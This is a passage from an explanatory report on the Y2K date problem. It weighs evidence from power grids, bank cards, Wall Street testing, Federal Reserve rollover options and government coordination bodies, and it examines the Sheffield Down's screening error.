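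734,000 × 0.40 ≈ 294,000 megawatts

734,000 × 0.50 = 367,000 megawatts

The continent had about 836,000 megawatts of generating capacity, more than twice what it would need, but many idle stations cannot start in time to stop a cascade. The highest failure rate compatible with the 40 tests was 7 per cent. If that share of the generation in use had failed at midnight, the grids would have lost 21,000 to 26,000 megawatts, roughly the output of 20 or more large reactors. Stations already running below full power could have quickly replaced some of that.

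Running too many power stations would also have been risky. When generation exceeds demand, voltage and frequency can rise, and factories that shut down for the night as a precaution would have added to the surplus. NERC therefore had to weigh the benefit of extra reserves against this risk, and it urged customers not to shut down plants that would normally run through the holiday. It also proposed sending less power over long distances so that the lines would have room for additional load if others failed.

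The NRC (1999) planned to have specialists watch foreign reactors from noon on 31 December, when the new year would already have reached East Asia, and be ready for chips set to an earlier time zone. Such chips mattered to the whole grid because equipment set to Greenwich time would reach 2000 everywhere at once, at 7 p.m. in New York, instead of one time zone at a time.

### What went wrong at midnight

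No cascade occurred. The nuclear industry reported its failures in unusual detail. Modern Power Systems counted 16 computer faults at nuclear plants worldwide: seven in the United States, five in Japan, and two each in Spain and Britain. Most affected monitoring or data transfer, and staff quickly corrected them.

EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* described several of the American faults. In Arkansas, computers that tracked movement in and out of radiation-controlled areas malfunctioned, so staff kept track by hand until they corrected the software. Computers that recorded weather data failed briefly at four reactors in New York and Connecticut. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, a screen failed to show monthly trends, and staff fixed it within two minutes.

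Grossman's *Y2K Came and Went* reports that computers at Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Number 2 plant in Japan reset their dates to February 2036. (The 2011 meltdowns happened at a different plant, Fukushima Number 1.) The date suggests that the computers stored time as the number of seconds since the start of 1900, using 32 binary digits, because that count runs out on 7 February 2036. A program that mistook the new year for midnight on 1 January 1900, then subtracted nine hours to convert Japanese time to Greenwich time, would get a negative number. A counter that cannot hold negative numbers would wrap round to its highest values, which fall in February 2036.

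Europhysics News (1999) reported that Tokyo Electric ran a Y2K simulation in April 1999. The simulation may or may not have included the affected computers, but the company's preparations missed a fault in them that appeared as soon as the date changed.

### Repairs, design or precautions

If spare generation had prevented a blackout, there should be reports of date faults shutting down power stations and other stations making up the loss. But the known faults at nuclear plants affected only supporting systems. Two American reactors shut down unexpectedly in the 30 hours before midnight, for reasons unrelated to Y2K, and the grid kept running without them, as it could have on any other day of the year.

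The grid's ability to survive a few losses had limits. In the summer of 1999, New York City, Chicago and several other areas had outages, and a study team at the U.S. Department of Energy concluded that the industry lacked the practices, policies and tools to assure acceptable reliability. The same grids were in use at the rollover, when demand was low and utilities had extra staff on duty. The ability to survive a few losses therefore cannot fully explain why no cascade occurred that night.

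The feared cascade most likely did not happen because very little of the equipment that kept electricity flowing depended on the year. Utilities found date problems in fewer than 3 per cent of critical components, and most of those problems would have been harmless even without repair. Very few places therefore had a fault that could have started a cascade.

Repairs probably prevented some power stations from shutting down, especially those with digital control systems. Without them, several stations with the same system might have failed together. Nobody can say whether that would have blacked out a region, because nobody had worked out how many stations the grids could lose at once. Low demand and extra generators would have mattered a great deal in that case.

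Utilities deciding what to do in 1998 did not have the 3 per cent figure, because it came from the testing. Even with it, a utility would still have had to find out which of its own components were faulty. Large investor-owned companies typically spent between $10 million and $100 million on Y2K. For most of their critical equipment, this money paid for tests that showed no repair was needed.

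## Banks and card payments: where the fault was real and testing was joint

Banks had much more to repair than utilities. A power station can usually run without knowing the year, but a bank's programs use dates to calculate interest, settle trades and decide whether a card is still valid. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, checked about 90 million lines of its own code and had to repair about 10 per cent, according to *United States*, a Yale Program on Financial Stability case study of the central bank's Y2K lending. Thomas recalled in the Gulf Times that the New York Stock Exchange finished correcting its systems by 1995, after seven years of work that cost $30 million.

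Even recent software could have the fault. Patrikis (1998), the second in command at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave Congress an example in *Mr. Patrikis discusses the implications of the Year 2000 computer problem*. American banks sent each other about $1.5 trillion a day through Fedwire. Programmers had written much of Fedwire in the previous five years with Y2K in mind, but they had reused some older code that could not handle the year 2000. Patrikis said that the repairs might have been incomplete without rigorous testing.

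Some financial errors were also hard to notice. In January 1999 an old system at a firm that collected data for fund managers treated the digit 9 as the end of a file and left out that month's figures. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that the managers received tables with scattered "N/A" entries and a wrong figure for the S&P 500 share index. Some did not learn of the problem for three weeks.

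### Cards that expired in "00"

Bank cards exposed the date fault years before 2000 because they carry expiry dates. Thomas wrote that 10 per cent of Visa card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999. This is a rare measurement of how often unrepaired equipment failed at an essential task.

Visa and MasterCard began warning banks in 1994 and advised them in 1996 not to issue cards expiring in 2000. American Banker's *Credit card issuers got a head start on fixes* reported that a supplier to the bank First USA issued cards with "00" expiry dates too soon. Shop terminals read the date as 1900, and the bank had to cancel and replace the cards. At Produce Palace, a grocer near Detroit, the tills crashed 105 times in one week as clerks tried to accept such cards. The grocer sued, and a mediator recommended compensation of $250,000.

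Visa threatened banks with monthly fines until they corrected their systems, and encouraged manufacturers to help shops upgrade old terminals. In October 1997 Visa and MasterCard let banks issue cards with "00" as the expiry year. Barclays started at once, and The Independent reported that the bank soon had more than a million in use and had received about 350 complaints of refused cards. About 140 came in October and only 30 in January. CBS News reported that, according to Visa, 99 per cent of the 14 million places that took its cards could now handle the date, which left about 140,000 that could not.

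The new cards also entered use gradually. By April 1998, 10 per cent of MasterCard's cards expired in 2000 or later, and another 5 per cent were changing over each month. While most customers still had older cards, a shop whose terminal failed could telephone for approval. A tenth of the card companies' machines had the same fault, but the companies could control how quickly customers encountered it.

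Cards therefore provide strong evidence that the fault could stop ordinary business and that repairs worked. They are weaker evidence that, without repairs, systems would have collapsed suddenly at the rollover. If the card companies had done nothing, terminals would have started refusing cards as soon as banks issued ones valid into 2000, and shops would have had a strong reason to fix their terminals well before the end of 1999.

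### Terminals that looked four days ahead

On 28 December 1999, many British shops reopened after Christmas and found that their terminals refused valid cards. The electronics firm Racal had made the terminals, and the bank HSBC had supplied most of them. The Register's *Y2K glitch vexes Boxing Day bargain hunters* (1999) reported that the fault affected up to 20,000 of Racal's estimated 180,000 terminals.

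HSBC explained in The Irish Times' *UK retailers hit by Y2K bug while airlines are upbeat* that the card terminals looked ahead four working days. On 28 December they compared that day's date with 1 January, which they read as being in 1900, and stopped working. From 1 January both dates would fall in the same year, and the fault would disappear. Until then, shopkeepers could telephone for approval or press a few keys before swiping the card. CBS News' *Y2K Credit Card Bug Hits UK* reported that queues grew but that the fault did not affect anyone's account balance.

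HSBC had installed these terminals only that summer, after years of publicity about Y2K. Racal said it did not know how its checks had missed the fault. Testers may have set the clock to 1 January 2000, the obvious date to try, when the terminals would have worked. They needed to test the last few days of 1999 to find the fault.

Another card fault appeared after the rollover, in software from a company called ICVerify. ClickZ's *The Y2K Bug Was in the Channel* reported that it affected about 6,000 shops.

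### Rehearsing January on Wall Street

American securities firms jointly tested how their systems would handle the change from 1999 to 2000. Their trade association ran a trial in July 1998 with 28 firms and 13 exchanges. The full "street-wide" test followed over six weekends in March and April 1999. According to the industry's regulator, the SEC (1999), almost 400 brokers, mutual funds and service companies took part, along with the exchanges and the organisations that settle trades. They set their systems to 29, 30 and 31 December 1999 and then 3 January 2000, the first working day of the new year, and put simulated trades through the whole process. The test cost more than $100 million.

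Its published error rates look inconsistent because they count different things. The Journal of Accountancy gave the number of expected results as 259,654 and said that Y2K problems affected less than 1 per cent of them. ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999) gave the more precise figure of 0.02 per cent:

259,654 × 0.0002 ≈ 52

The SEC counted only four Y2K errors, but these could account for all 52 results because one faulty system can spoil several trades. In some cases the only fault was that a report printed 1900.

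The SEC also said that more than 97 per cent of the expected results came out right. If the figure was close to 97 per cent, nearly 7,800 results failed. The test was designed to find date faults, but after the repairs they caused only about 52 of these failures, or less than 1 per cent. Finkelstein found that other reports of Y2K failures lacked this kind of baseline, a count of failures from all causes.

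The street-wide test was scripted and, like the live tests at power stations, covered only repaired systems. An article on LLRX, a legal research website, described it as less demanding than firms' uncontrolled internal tests, but reported that even Yardeni thought it went well beyond what anyone else was doing.

Joint testing was easier in finance than in electricity because stock markets close at weekends. Hundreds of firms could move their computer clocks forward together without interrupting service, whereas telephone companies could seldom spare live circuits for utilities to test.

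Financial regulators could also force firms to prepare. Four US agencies inspected banks on site instead of relying on the banks' own reports. The FFIEC, the council that coordinates the regulators, reported that they had rated 99 per cent of federally insured institutions satisfactory by 30 June 1999. The SEC ordered brokers not ready by 15 November to stop taking new business and wind down by 1 December.

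### The Joint Year 2000 Council

No regulator had such powers over all the world's banks. In April 1998, four international committees, for banking, payments, insurance and securities, set up the Joint Year 2000 Council, with Patrikis as chairman. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, provided the Council's staff. Patrikis told Congress that the Council would not be a global regulator and could not guarantee that any market would be ready.

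The Council relied mainly on publicity. It wrote to almost 600 officials in more than 170 countries and planned a web page for each country, listing its regulators, payment systems and tests. If a country did not reply, foreign banks would see a blank page. Patrikis called this "an exercise in peer pressure". He doubted that reliable information about individual firms would ever become public, because lawyers would tell firms that expected to be ready not to promise too much, and firms that expected to be late would avoid admitting it.

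Testing mattered even more because a backup site with the same software would fail too, and Patrikis said building a second system from scratch was often impractical. One banker said the alternative was to keep testing.

The largest cross-border rehearsal was on 12 and 13 June 1999. IT World Canada's *Banks emerge unscathed from Y2K test* reported that payment systems in countries including the United States, Japan and Germany simulated 3 and 4 January 2000. Hong Kong banks processed test payments to or from ten countries, according to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Participation of the Hong Kong Banking Sector in Year 2000 Global Payments* (1999).

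In July 1999, many banks still had not tested their link to SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT handled over three million messages a day and required its users to take part in a test, but BIS's *Joint Year 2000 Council's Round Table meeting indicates progress on readiness* (1999) called participation "relatively low". The Council could only urge national regulators to check whether their banks had taken part.

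In January 1999 the Council advised firms to concentrate on internal testing, which experience had shown to be the most important kind for detecting problems (BIS 1999). Joint tests mainly checked that repaired systems worked with each other, and gave firms some reason to trust their trading partners.

### Emergency loans sold in advance

That trust was still limited in the summer of 1999. Drossos and Hilton (2000) explained in *The Federal Reserve's Contingency Financing Plan for the Century Date Change* that a bank or bond dealer might be confident in its own computers but could not judge anyone else's. Many therefore planned to trade and lend less around the new year.

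This was dangerous for dealers in government bonds, who borrow every day to pay for the bonds they hold. They borrow mostly through repurchase agreements, or repos, which are in effect very short loans secured by bonds. If lenders stayed away, dealers would have to pay extreme interest rates or default, even if every computer worked.

Interest rates already reflected fear of the date change. *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2006) reported that the gap between three-month and one-month rates jumped from 0.13 to 0.68 percentage points on 29 September 1999, the day three-month loans between banks began to reach the end of the year. It found no comparable jumps in the three previous years.

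The Federal Reserve responded by selling dealers the right to borrow from it. Each option covered $50 million, lent overnight against collateral, at 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target for overnight rates. If the target was 5.5 per cent, the holder could borrow at 7 per cent however high the market rate went. On any night, the option was worth

$50 million × (market rate − target rate − 1.5%) ÷ 360

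or nothing if the market rate was below the limit. If the market rate reached 9 per cent, for example, the holder would save 2 percentage points, or about $2,800 for the night.

Each option covered one of three weeks, beginning 23 December, 30 December or 6 January. In seven auctions, the Federal Reserve sold options on $481 billion of loans, including $223 billion for the week of the rollover, and collected only $6.07 million.

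### What the price implied

Dealers bid in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point of yearly interest) for each night of cover. The price for the rollover week rose, then fell sharply.

| Auction in 1999 | Price for the rollover week (basis points) | Expected rate swings, compared with the week before |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | 10 | 2.49 times |
| 27 October | 15 | 2.62 times |
| 3 November | 16 | 2.19 times |
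| 10 November | 8 | 2.31 times |
| 17 November | 8 | 2.53 times |
| 23 November | 4 | 2.01 times |
| 1 December | 2 | 1.70 times |

Even at the peak, a week's cover for a $50 million loan cost only about $1,600. A rough way to turn the price into a forecast is to treat it as the average saving that buyers expected:

price ≈ P(market rate above the limit) × average excess over the limit

At a price of 16 basis points, a dealer who expected any crisis to push rates 5 percentage points (500 basis points) above the limit was paying for a 3.2 per cent chance of a crisis on an average night that week. If the dealer expected rates to exceed the limit by only 1 point, the chance was 16 per cent. By 1 December the same calculations give 0.4 and 2 per cent. A likely small crisis and an unlikely large one could produce the same price. Buyers of insurance also usually pay more than they expect to get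 back, so the dealers' real estimates were probably lower.

Some of the options' price had nothing to do with computers, because overnight rates often jump at the end of a year. One of the two ways Sundaresan and Wang allowed for this was to check past rates. Between May 1991 and October 1999, the repo rate was never more than 1.45 points above the target, just under the options' 1.5-point threshold, so an ordinary year-end would probably have left them worthless.

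Sundaresan and Wang also used a standard pricing formula to calculate how large the swings in interest rates would have to be to justify each price. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the result for the rollover week to that for the week before. In the past, rates had varied about 2.03 times as much around the end of a quarter as at other times. In the first five auctions the ratio was higher than 2.03, which they took as a sign of extra fear about Y2K, "although not solid evidence". By the last auction, dealers seemed to expect a calmer new year than usual.

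Dealers did not seem to expect a long crisis. After allowing for the later date, Sundaresan and Wang found that options for the week of 6 January implied about the same swings as those for the week before the rollover. This is hard to reconcile with a prolonged breakdown in lending, but it does not rule out the recession Yardeni feared, which business failures could cause without a shortage of overnight cash.

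### A price for fear of a cash shortage

The options paid out only if overnight rates rose far enough, whatever the cause. Thousands of companies could send out wrong bills without affecting that rate. Frightened lenders could push it up even if no computer failed, which Peter Fisher of the New York Federal Reserve called the risk of "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The options' price therefore reflected both the chance of computer failures and dealers' guesses about how others would react to the threat.

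The Federal Reserve, which sold the options, was also trying to change the outcome. It offered more of them when demand was strong, and members of its policy committee hoped that the announcement alone would calm the market. This makes the fall from 16 basis points to 2 hard to interpret. Dealers may have become less worried about computers, or they may have bought enough insurance.

Sundaresan and Wang argued that the options themselves reduced the fear. Investors accept a lower yield on the newest government bonds because they are the easiest to sell, and the yield gap between new and older bonds usually widens when cash is scarce. In 1999 the gap narrowed as the fear implied by the option prices fell. Adding those prices to a standard model raised the share of the gap's variation it explained from 37 to 66 per cent.

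This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Sundaresan and Wang had only seven auctions and filled in the days between them with straight lines. Anything else that declined steadily that autumn, including worry about unfinished repairs, could have produced a similar match. A better argument for their view is that fear persisted where the options offered no protection. In December, the interest rate non-financial companies paid on unsecured one-month loans rose from 0.32 to 1.16 percentage points above the government's. If good news about computers had calmed the dealers, it should have calmed these lenders too. However, one-month loans began to run past the new year only in December, so some of the rise may have been due to timing.

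On 1 January 2000 American regulators detected no significant disruption at banks, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2000). Overnight rates stayed well below the level at which the Federal Reserve's options would have paid, and nobody exercised one. Drossos and Hilton thought that the Federal Reserve's other lending might have kept rates down, so we cannot tell from the low rates whether the dealers' fears were reasonable.

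## The coordination network and the mapping of dependencies

Banks and brokers rehearsed January 2000 together partly because regulators could shut down firms that were not ready. Few other industries had such strict regulators, and nobody was in charge of the links between industries, such as a hospital's need for water or a telephone exchange's need for electricity. From 1998, governments set up bodies to deal with these links, but most could ask firms for information and not order repairs.

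### Persuasion in Washington and London

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, three months after Senator Bennett wrote to him about the lack of national leadership. His order gave every government department a seat and put an assistant to the president in charge. Clinton chose John Koskinen, who could oversee federal agencies but had no authority over private firms. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, Bennett wanted the Council to have "actual power, authority, and accountability". Yardeni titled a section of his online book "Clinton's New Council Too Weak".

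The government had more control over its own computers. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes how agencies reported to the budget office every quarter, a House subcommittee graded them, and Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency money. The budget office reported that 21 per cent of critical systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9 per cent in December 1999. Auditors checked some of the work behind these figures, and Department of Defense auditors alone wrote more than 200 reports.

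To reach everyone else, the Council set up more than 25 working groups, each covering one sector. One or more federal agencies led each group, and together the groups worked with over 250 outside organisations, including NERC.

Britain's equivalent was Action 2000, a company that the government created to warn small businesses and later put in charge of a forum for essential services. It had no legal power to demand information either, but the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) explains that Action 2000 could embarrass firms, which knew it would publicly name any that fell behind. A "responsible body" in each sector commissioned an outside assessment, and Action 2000 published the results as colours in newspaper advertisements from April 1999. Blue meant that the assessors had found no risk of material disruption.

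The water regulator, Ofwat, sent independent engineers to inspect companies' documents, question staff and watch tests. They rated the whole industry amber in October 1998 and blue by June 1999. These ratings are better evidence of progress than the American surveys, in which companies mostly graded themselves.

### A law to make firms talk

American firms had good reasons to keep their test results private. If a manufacturer admitted that its controller had a date fault, customers could use the admission in court, and they could also sue if it wrongly said the controller was sound. Executives also worried about investors. In March 1998, companies' SEC disclosures contained disappointingly little about Y2K, and private conversations with Senate staff suggested that many companies preferred a fine to a fall in their share price.

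According to Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*, the White House sent Congress a draft law in July 1998. Clinton signed the final version, the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (U.S. Congress, 1998), on 19 October.

| What firms feared | What the law provided | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| An admission would become evidence of a fault | Private parties suing the firm could not use a written, labelled "readiness disclosure" to prove that its contents were true | Fraud, bad faith and some contract claims |
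| An honest mistake would lead to damages | The person suing had to show that the firm knew its statement was false, meant to deceive or was reckless | Sales claims made to consumers |
| Comparing results with competitors would break antitrust law | Firms could cooperate on Y2K repairs until July 2001 | Boycotts, price-fixing and dividing up markets |
| Answers to government surveys would become public | Agencies could promise to keep answers confidential and out of civil lawsuits | Information obtained independently or released with the firm's consent |

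The law protected only what firms said. A customer whose controller failed could still sue over the failure, so manufacturers had a reason to repair their controllers.

The President's Council credited the law with making firms more open. GAO reported that several large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and that power industry leaders held regional conferences where local companies could hear about test results and embedded chips. But nobody compared these firms with others that lacked the law's protection, and the approaching deadline would have encouraged sharing anyway. Four months after the law took effect, the Senate committee still called disclosure poor "with few exceptions".

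The promise of confidentiality made firms more willing to answer surveys, but it also prevented outsiders from checking the answers. The committee complained that industries had kept many survey results from the public and even from the committee.

### Finding out who needed whom

A firm that had repaired its own systems still depended on others. Telephone companies therefore assessed the power companies that supplied them, banks assessed telephone companies, and large buyers questioned their suppliers.

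Manufacturers' answers about compliance were often little help. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, part of a study of how the US Air Force handled Y2K, quotes a typical statement, in which a manufacturer warned that its products would not be compliant unless the rest of the customer's computer was too. A buyer could collect such a statement for every component and still not know whether the whole system would work. In a test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, supposedly compliant systems had date problems.

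The British government tried to map dependencies across the whole country, which it had never attempted before. Ernst & Young, an accounting firm working for the Cabinet Office, identified 58 main processes behind essential services and more than 1,000 subsidiary ones. If each direction counts separately, 58 processes have 3,306 possible dependencies (58 × 57), and 1,000 processes have 999,000. Most of these dependencies do not exist, but nobody could investigate every possible one, so the mappers had to decide which services mattered most and work back from them.

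The US Department of Defense mapped its dependencies with what it called thin-line analysis. Analysts started from a military mission and followed the information it needed from one system to the next. They treated every system on that path as critical, and the department tested the path as a whole. It ran 31 major end-to-end tests, along with other exercises. Civilian agencies took a similar approach. The Department of Housing and Urban Development listed the links between its own systems and with outside partners, ranked them by risk, and tested the most important with clocks set to current and future dates.

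Other links crossed several organisations, so it was unclear who should test them. In April 1998 GAO recommended that the President's Council name a lead agency to arrange end-to-end tests for each priority. In March 1999 the budget office named lead agencies for 42 programmes, including food stamps and Medicare. State governments ran ten of these, so payments could fail even if a federal agency had repaired all its own computers.

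At the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, a system that tracked nuclear material depended on transferring files from one part of its software to another. Staff had updated and tested their contingency plans because of Y2K. After the rollover, a transfer failed because one part had begun to put four-digit years in file names while the other still expected two digits. Staff followed the contingency plan and moved the data on magnetic tape, then corrected the fault a short time later.

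This kind of mismatch made date expansion risky, and testing either part alone could easily have missed it. The plan worked because staff could move the data another way without knowing why the transfer had failed. A contingency plan can therefore protect against faults that the mapping misses, as long as the fallback does not share them.

### When mapping had no stopping point

Air Force managers found no clear point at which to stop looking for dependencies. Each squadron had a plan for operating during a disruption, but few plans covered services the squadron did not control. Managers extended the plans to the whole base, then to nearby communities and the foreign countries that supplied overseas bases.

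Senior officers made this harder by refusing to accept any risk. To them, a failure could end a career, and a lawyer might later ask whether they had done everything possible. Computer managers dealt with failures every day and wanted to concentrate on the few that would matter. The senior officers prevailed, and one unit spent months on inventories, even checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant. Auditors at one command took the position "If it's got power, check it." Managers also spent days reporting on systems so unimportant that staff could replace them with pencil and paper.

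The Air Force changed up to half of the items in its computer inventory, but only about 2 to 5 per cent of traditional equipment such as generators and alarms. These are rough estimates, and some of the changes were upgrades it needed anyway, but the difference suggests that checking everything with equal care was a poor use of staff. Several managers said in the study that the response had cost more than it was worth, although the study considered the leaders' caution reasonable given what they knew.

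### A centre for 170 countries

The United Nations passed a resolution on Y2K cooperation in June 1998, and that December it hosted officials from more than 120 countries, who wanted a body to coordinate their work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999 under UN auspices, with money from the World Bank. It was never formally part of either organisation, so it could avoid their slower procedures. It sent a bulletin about every ten days to over 400 people in more than 170 countries, and it organised 45 regional conferences.

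The Center mainly passed on information, including other countries' test results, and could not order a country to repair anything. Aid agencies and development banks provided more than $100 million in direct help and another $169 million in loans, small sums compared with what private organisations spent.

The UK Government reports that a British military medical agency checked its equipment jointly with Scotland's health service and the Canadian military's medical authority, and estimated that this saved £250,000. The same report claims that several countries ignored advice from Britain's Met Office about weather equipment and had failures at the rollover. This is closer to a real comparison than most of the evidence for coordination, but the report does not name the countries or say how many others ignored the advice without trouble.

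The Center also argued that people close to a dependency understood it best. Some observers feared for Russian gas supplies, but Finland's gas company, which bought all its gas from Russia, publicly dismissed the worry. It was right. The company knew its supplier well and had much to lose if it was wrong, but it also had a commercial reason to reassure its customers, so this one correct prediction is weak evidence for the Center's general claim.

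### Russian officers in Colorado

American officials worried that a computer failure might blind Russia's missile-warning satellites. Russian commanders with blank or faulty screens might then misjudge what was happening. The officials did not expect missiles to launch automatically, because Russian procedures required people to turn the keys, as SpaceWar reported.

The United States and Russia had agreed in 1998 to build a joint warning centre in Russia, but could not finish it before the end of 1999. Garamone (1999), in *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, reported that Russia had accepted a temporary centre in Colorado instead. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* reports that 18 Russian officers worked there from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000.

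Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). They watched data from the American warning system. If the data showed a launch anywhere, they would discuss it and report to Moscow over a secure telephone line. If Russia's own system failed, officers in Moscow could call to ask their colleagues what the American screens showed.

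The American system was separate from the Russian one, and its operators were fairly confident that it would work. But all the centre's data came from the United States, so a Russian commander who already suspected an American attack might not have believed it, even if a Russian officer at the centre had passed it on. This was not tested that night, and American officials described the centre mainly as a way to build confidence.

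### Forecasts of a quiet night

Clinton (1999) ordered the creation of an Information Coordination Center that June to collect reports during the rollover. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported that the centre ran around the clock from 30 December to 3 January. According to the Senate committee, it had 175 to 200 staff but did not make decisions. Agencies and 11 private information centres reported problems to it. Every sector started as green and changed to yellow or red only if someone reported significant trouble, so a sector that failed to report looked the same as one with no significant trouble.

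The International Y2K Cooperation Center ran a similar watch for 159 countries. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the Center's website, although reliable news services had found some in those countries. The Center's director, Bruce McConnell, acknowledged in a conference call that most countries might have reported only serious faults, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, a record by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan, by contrast, had required institutions even in its most remote regions to report any fault that might be related to Y2K. The Center's reports could therefore reveal a national emergency, but they could not be used to count small failures or compare countries fairly.

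The Center published three forecasts before the rollover, beginning in September 1999. In them, it predicted few if any serious disruptions and no nuclear safety incidents. In its December report, it expected the combined effect of the errors to be "moderate", according to the E-Commerce Times. It cited the repair effort, the limited use of digital controls in most infrastructure, and society's general resilience. Aid agencies still prepared for a worse outcome. Government Executive (1999) described plans for the World Bank and others to help countries find faults, and for a UN office to coordinate food and clothing if needed.

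These forecasts were much closer to the outcome than Yardeni's, but they came at least 18 months after his, when much more test evidence was available. The Center gave no probabilities in the summary of its record, so we cannot calculate a Brier score. "Moderate" could describe many outcomes, and the Center later called the actual problems minor.

The Center said that national coordinators had "almost invariably" predicted the outcome better than outsiders. It argued that the coordinators had good reason to be cautious because the public would hold them responsible. They may well have known more, but the quiet rollover doesn't prove it, because a coordinator who predicted little trouble would have been right whether they had checked everything or nothing.

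The Center concluded from the quiet rollover that infrastructures were "both connected and resilient". The mapping supported the claim that they were connected, since organisations had found many dependencies they had not known about. The Center judged them resilient because operators kept public services running while handling the faults that occurred. This shows that operators could manage a small number of faults with extra staff on duty and fresh contingency plans, but not how they would have coped with thousands. The National Academies study left open whether organisations had solved their problems or the infrastructure was robust to begin with.

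### Credit for the result

Koskinen and McConnell were less cautious in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). Koskinen said that the repairs had prevented massive disruption, and McConnell said that "hard work" had averted a crisis. Yet two of the three reasons in the Center's December forecast were unrelated to repairs, and the Center admitted in its final report that nobody would ever know the full extent of the threat.

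Their organisations also largely reviewed their own work. The Center let national coordinators comment on its final report before publication, although it also used four independent reviewers. The British government relied partly on departments' assessments of their own programmes, and GAO did not check the lessons that agencies submitted. Both governments could still point to real gains, such as equipment lists that many organisations had never had and tests they did not need to repeat. These gains are good evidence that coordination made repairs faster and cheaper, but they do not show how many failures it prevented.

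### What remained

| Created for Y2K | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| US–Russian centre | Closed in January 2000; its planned permanent successor was still only an agreement that June |
| Senate special committee | Disbanded on 29 February 2000 |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Scheduled to disband on 1 March 2000 |
| President's Council | Closed at the end of March 2000 |
| Disclosure law | Stopped covering new statements after 14 July 2001 |
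| Britain's map of essential services | Survived, but would go out of date unless someone maintained it |

Some of the methods outlasted the organisations. By June 2000, the American banking and telephone industries each had a centre for sharing information about security threats, and Congress was considering a computer security law modelled on the disclosure law. But GAO found that the government had not sustained the central leadership it had given Y2K, and suggested a permanent chief information officer for the whole government. The budget office replied that Y2K had been easier than computer security because it had a fixed deadline, whereas attackers kept changing their methods.

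The National Academies found that few lessons from Y2K carried over within the Air Force. Many managers had learned that computer failures were a problem for the whole organisation, yet the Air Force gave the job of protecting critical infrastructure to its communications staff. One officer said they were "fighting the same battles" again. The new inventory of systems also needed money to stay current, and it would have given an enemy a list of targets.

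Managers also disagreed about standardisation. Those who installed software wanted every base to use the same versions, which would have simplified repairs and records. Security staff wanted some variety because, as one said, "one hole gets you in everywhere" when the software is identical.

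## The failures that did occur

A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, was still sending pregnant women wrong test results because of a date fault when the President's Council closed at the end of March 2000. The fault continued until late May and probably hurt more people than any other known Y2K failure.

### Sheffield: a wrong age and a believable risk

The laboratory, at the Northern General Hospital, estimated the risk that a fetus had Down's syndrome. Chozos (2009), in *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service*, a doctoral thesis that reconstructs the case from the official inquiry, explains the calculation. The program started with the known risk for the mother's age at delivery, which rises steeply in older women. It then adjusted this for substances in her blood, using a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such blood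 results are when the fetus has Down's syndrome than when it does not:

final odds = odds for the mother's age × likelihood ratio

Amniocentesis, a test of fluid from the womb, gives a definite answer, but about 1 in 200 procedures causes a miscarriage. Doctors therefore offered it only to women whose final risk was above a cut-off, which most centres set between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300.

Suppose a woman's age gives her a risk of 1 in 150 and her blood results double the odds. Her final risk is about 1 in 75, so her doctor offers the test. If the program wrongly starts from 1 in 1,500, a typical risk for a much younger woman, the same blood results give about 1 in 750, so she hears that her risk is low.

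The date fault had this kind of effect from the first working days of January. *Down's syndrome risks*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, describes the case of Jane Green, who was told in February that her Down's syndrome risk was 1 in 1,320, when the corrected figure was 1 in 80. If the correction changed only her age, the program had understated the odds for her age by a factor of nearly 17 (1,319 ÷ 79).

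The Sheffield program produced low risks that looked normal. When staff later corrected two women's dates of birth, the risks did not change, which suggests that the program was giving every woman the same low starting risk. If it had only dropped the minus sign from a negative age, it would have treated a 38-year-old as 62, and someone would probably have questioned the result.

### Twenty weeks to find, 37 minutes to fix

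The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reported that the laboratory had wrongly told 154 women, most of them over 35, that they were at low risk. They were among 4,000 women screened at nine hospitals in about 20 weeks, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. On average, then, the laboratory missed nearly eight high-risk results a week, but each hospital missed fewer than one:

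154 ÷ 20 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.86

The laboratory therefore had the best chance of noticing, but people outside it noticed first. In mid-January a senior nurse at another hospital telephoned to say she was seeing too few high-risk results. She soon called again about an older woman whose low risk made no sense to her. The laboratory officer who took the call asked the colleague who had tested the program for Y2K, who said the testing had gone well. The officer therefore did not record the complaint in the book for abnormal results.

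By early May a midwife at a third hospital had twice reported the same concern by telephone. Staff had requested an audit in April, but nobody had yet carried it out. When the audit results reached the head of department on 18 May, he did not realise what they were. On 23 May another member of staff read the audit and saw that high-risk results were scarce at every hospital. The next day one of the program's original developers logged in, then found and corrected the fault in 37 minutes.

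By then the affected women were between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant. Two chose late abortions. The Independent reported that four others gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, while Chozos reports two such births and 158 wrong results. The fault did not cause the condition, but it denied the women the choice of amniocentesis at the normal time. Some might have declined it anyway.

The Sheffield case is a strong argument against fix on failure for any program whose wrong answers look plausible, because the owner may not notice the failure. The laboratory had tested its program rather than wait for it to fail, but the test made staff less willing to believe the warnings. They attributed the odd results to a different mix of women being screened. The inquiry blamed "a degree of overconfidence" in the software after years of successful screening.

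### A repair that stopped a spy-satellite station

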